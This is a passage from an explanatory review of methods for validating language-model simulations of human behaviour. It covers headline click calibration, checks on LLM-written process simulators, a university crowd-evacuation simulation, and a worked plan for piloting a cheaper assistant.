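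Comparability restates Lucas's requirement, because the calibration function has to stay the same when conditions change. Surrogacy also requires the simulated response to capture everything about the change that matters to people.

Persson and colleagues tested the method on headline experiments that the website Upworthy ran between 2013 and 2015. They picked 417 tests in which one headline was a question and the other wasn't. They had GPT-4o-mini predict each headline's click rate ten times and averaged the predictions. Averaging reduces the random variation in single predictions, which hides part of their relationship with real clicks.

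| Method | Effect of a question on the click rate (percentage points) | Share of the real effect |
|---|---|---|
| Real readers | −0.116 | 100% |
| Simulation alone | −0.045 | 39% |
| Calibrated with a straight line | −0.056 | 48% |
| Calibrated with gradient-boosted trees | −0.072 | 62% |
| Calibrated with a random forest | −0.079 | 68% |

The two flexible methods, the trees and the forest, narrow the gap, though the best estimate still misses about a third of the effect. The remaining gap could be chance, and the paper concludes that the methods close it. But their estimates are about twice as uncertain as the raw simulation's, which makes a gap harder to detect.

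To see whether calibration lasts, Persson and colleagues calibrated on the earliest 333 tests and predicted the latest 84. Conditions had changed so much that, by their measure, the early and late data overlapped by only about 18%. The straight line predicted click rates that were too low by 0.2 points on average, more than the whole effect of a question. The errors of the flexible methods were under 0.1 points and could have been due to chance. However, the reported error in the treatment effect was at most 0.013 points for every method, about a ninth of the effect in the full set of tests. Click rates had shifted by about the same amount for both kinds of headline, so most of the error cancelled.

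This is encouraging for a company that keeps testing the same kind of change. The early and late tests both compared question headlines with other headlines, on one website, within about two years. They don't show whether the calibration would work for a new kind of headline or a new product. Persson and colleagues also derived a limit on how large the error could be, but here it was 3.3 on a scale where no effect can exceed 1, so it ruled nothing out.

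They point out that the type of training data matters too. A model fine-tuned on ordinary product logs should imitate users better, but it is unlikely to learn how users respond to changes, because nobody labelled or varied the changes. Most user simulators are trained on such logs. Training on past experiments gives a model a better chance of predicting how users will respond to a new change, especially if it resembles the ones already tested.

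### Checking one kind of change at a time

A single overall judgment of a simulator can hide the changes it handles badly. Abdul-Muumin, Amiri Golilarz and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Reproducing History Is Not Enough*, using programs that language models write to simulate processes such as loan applications and factory orders. Developers usually accept such a program if it reproduces past records. One loan program did so perfectly, but every applicant in those records had taken exactly one day to fill in a form, and the program used one day for everyone. When the researchers asked what would happen if an applicant finished in one second, the program still added a day, which is the problem Haavelmo described.

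The proposed alternative, Vouch, tests a program on the kind of change each question is about. For the question about the form, it makes another applicant take an hour longer, then checks that this applicant's results change and that nothing earlier does. It also records which kinds of change a program has failed, so it can reject later answers that depend on them.

Programs written by two Claude models gave 6,352 answers, of which 277 were wrong. Of the wrong answers, 207 came from programs that had reproduced the relevant records, but Vouch accepted only 5. Vouch also rejected 430 correct answers, about 7% of the correct answers given. Almost all of the improvement came from one of the three systems that generated the programs, so a developer with better programs would gain less from Vouch.

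Vouch left the user with no forecast once the rules changed. When the researchers added one worker to a team, 47% of the programs' answers were wrong. Every program failed the check against the records produced under the new rules, so Vouch rejected everything, which is safer than accepting wrong answers.

Simulated people are harder to check like this because there is no rulebook for how a person must respond. Weaker checks are still possible, such as testing whether purchases fall as the price rises, a check that Gui and Toubia's simulated shoppers would have failed. A developer could keep a similar record for a user simulator, with separate pass or fail results for price, speed, tone and error rate.

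It also helps to check the steps through which a change is supposed to work. Shao and colleagues simulated two experiments that told people how many others supported action on climate change or were concerned about it. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed three of the tests on people's intentions, though a forecast of no effect would have passed them too. Real people's beliefs about others moved by 0.351 standard deviations, while the simulated people's moved by only 0.065. A researcher who looked only at intentions would have missed how little the information changed the simulated people's beliefs.

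*The Digital Twin Counterfactual Framework* (Laudy, 2026) proposes a general set of checks but doesn't test them on a simulator. Accuracy under one condition is more likely to carry over to another if the two are similar, such as two doses of the same drug rather than a drug and surgery, and if the simulator has been tested against some human data from both. Laudy recommends reporting the error under each condition separately and comparing simulated effects with those from a real experiment. Another check uses two conditions that should produce the same result. For example, a developer could present the same assistant under two names that mean nothing to users and see whether simulated users respond differently.

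Some questions remain unanswerable even with plenty of human data. In one of Laudy's examples, two simulators correctly predict people's results with and without a treatment, including the average benefit of 1 point. But one implies that 87% of people benefit, and the other implies 61%. An ordinary experiment can't show which is right, because nobody is both treated and untreated at the same time. A developer can therefore check whether a new assistant helps users on average, but has to rely on assumptions to say how many it leaves worse off.

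### From a graduation ceremony to an emergency

Officials often want simulations of events that they can't test. For *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?*, Li, Das and Shirado (2025) spent 16 months building simulations with a university's emergency-planning team. Their first version showed how rumours might spread among 100 students during a lockdown. The planners distrusted it because they had no way to check it against real messages.

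The researchers then simulated the university's graduation ceremony, which the officials see every year. GPT-4.1 generated each simulated person's intended destination and messages to others, and a simpler program moved the people around the stadium. When the researchers watched the real ceremony in May 2025, they found that they had left out the families. More than half of those present were relatives or friends, and the worst crowding occurred where students went to find them. After the researchers added families and expanded the simulation to about 13,000 people, it matched the crowding and the roughly 20 minutes that people normally took to leave.

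Because of that match, the officials agreed to consider simulated storms and bomb threats, a step that Li and colleagues call a trust bootstrap. In the storm simulation, 80% of people got out in 23% less time when an extra exit was opened in the north-west corner, while moving the volunteers who direct the crowd made little difference. The university began reviewing whether the exit was feasible, and adopted new guidance for the volunteers and separate procedures for different kinds of emergency.

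The officials' trust isn't evidence of how the simulation would perform in an emergency, because the ordinary ceremony only tested it when nobody was afraid. The ceremony was also a weak test of the final version, because the researchers had redesigned the simulation after seeing that ceremony. The next year's ceremony would be a fairer test. A year in which one exit was closed would be better still, since it would show whether the simulation predicts the effect of a change.

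We can apply a conclusion from the familiar case to the new one if it depends only on relationships likely to hold in both. The width of a gate and the number of people who can pass through it each minute are the same in a storm. But fear may well change whether students first look for their parents, or obey a volunteer. The predicted benefit of the extra exit is more credible than a forecast of how people would respond to an announcement, because it depends partly on the layout, though it also assumes that frightened people would use an unfamiliar exit. A fire drill could test some of this. Li and colleagues had no observations of people under real threat and didn't test whether the new procedures made anyone safer.

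The strength of evidence needed also depends on how much harm a mistake could do. Showing volunteers a video of where crowds may form is useful even if the details are wrong, but closing an existing exit because of the same simulation would need much stronger evidence.

### Planning a test for a new assistant

Suppose a developer wants to replace an assistant that errs 5% of the time with a cheaper one that errs 8% of the time. The developer will release the cheaper assistant only if no more than 6% of its answers contain an error that users miss. All the numbers in this example are invented.

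The developer should first name the relationship that must stay fixed. This could be how users weigh the expected harm of an error against the effort of checking, but it can't be the share of answers they check, as in the earlier example. Writing the relationship down also helps the developer see what would break it, such as a more confident writing style that hides errors.

Next, the developer should use a past change of the same kind for counterfactual validation. If an earlier release changed the error rate, the developer can build the simulator only from data collected before that release and see whether it predicts how checking changed afterwards. The simulator should at least beat a forecast of no change. A past increase in errors would be the best test, because people may lose trust faster than they gain it. The human data must also be precise enough to judge the simulator's accuracy.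 If checking rates vary between users with a standard deviation of 30 points, Shao and colleagues' formula implies that showing even a perfect simulator to be within 6 points of the real change requires more than about 135 users in each group.

Before seeing any results from people, the developer should then work out how large an error would change the decision. If simulated users check 40% of the cheaper assistant's answers, they miss errors in 8% × 0.60 = 4.8% of answers. Missed errors reach the 6% limit when checking falls to 25%, so the simulator can overstate checking by up to 15 points without changing the decision. Choosing the acceptable error afterwards can make a poor simulator look good. In Shao and colleagues' reanalysis of 156 comparisons, simulated people who ignored every intervention would have appeared to respond correctly in about 49 comparisons if the researchers had chosen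 each acceptable error after seeing the predictions, but in fewer than 2 if they had fixed it in advance.

Finally, the developer needs a small human pilot under the new condition, with people whose data weren't used to build the simulator. Suppose 150 randomly chosen users get the cheaper assistant for two months, long enough to learn how often it errs, and the developer counts separately anyone who leaves. If the users check 34% of answers on average, the 95% interval runs from about 29% to 39%. The whole interval is above 25%, so the developer can release the assistant even though the simulator's estimate was 6 points too high. If they check 27%, the interval includes 25% and the developer needs more people. Prediction-powered inference could help a little, but with the gains reported so far, 150 users would give only about as much precision as 170 would without it.

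Persson and colleagues suggest choosing the size of the pilot by weighing its cost against the expected cost of a wrong decision. If each pilot user costs £5, 150 of them cost £750. If releasing the wrong assistant would cost £100,000, the pilot pays for itself if it reduces the chance of that mistake by more than 0.75 percentage points. For a cheap, reversible change that resembles many earlier ones, the developer may reasonably skip the pilot. Persson and colleagues recommend relying almost entirely on people when a change is new and mistakes are expensive, and using the simulation only to generate ideas.
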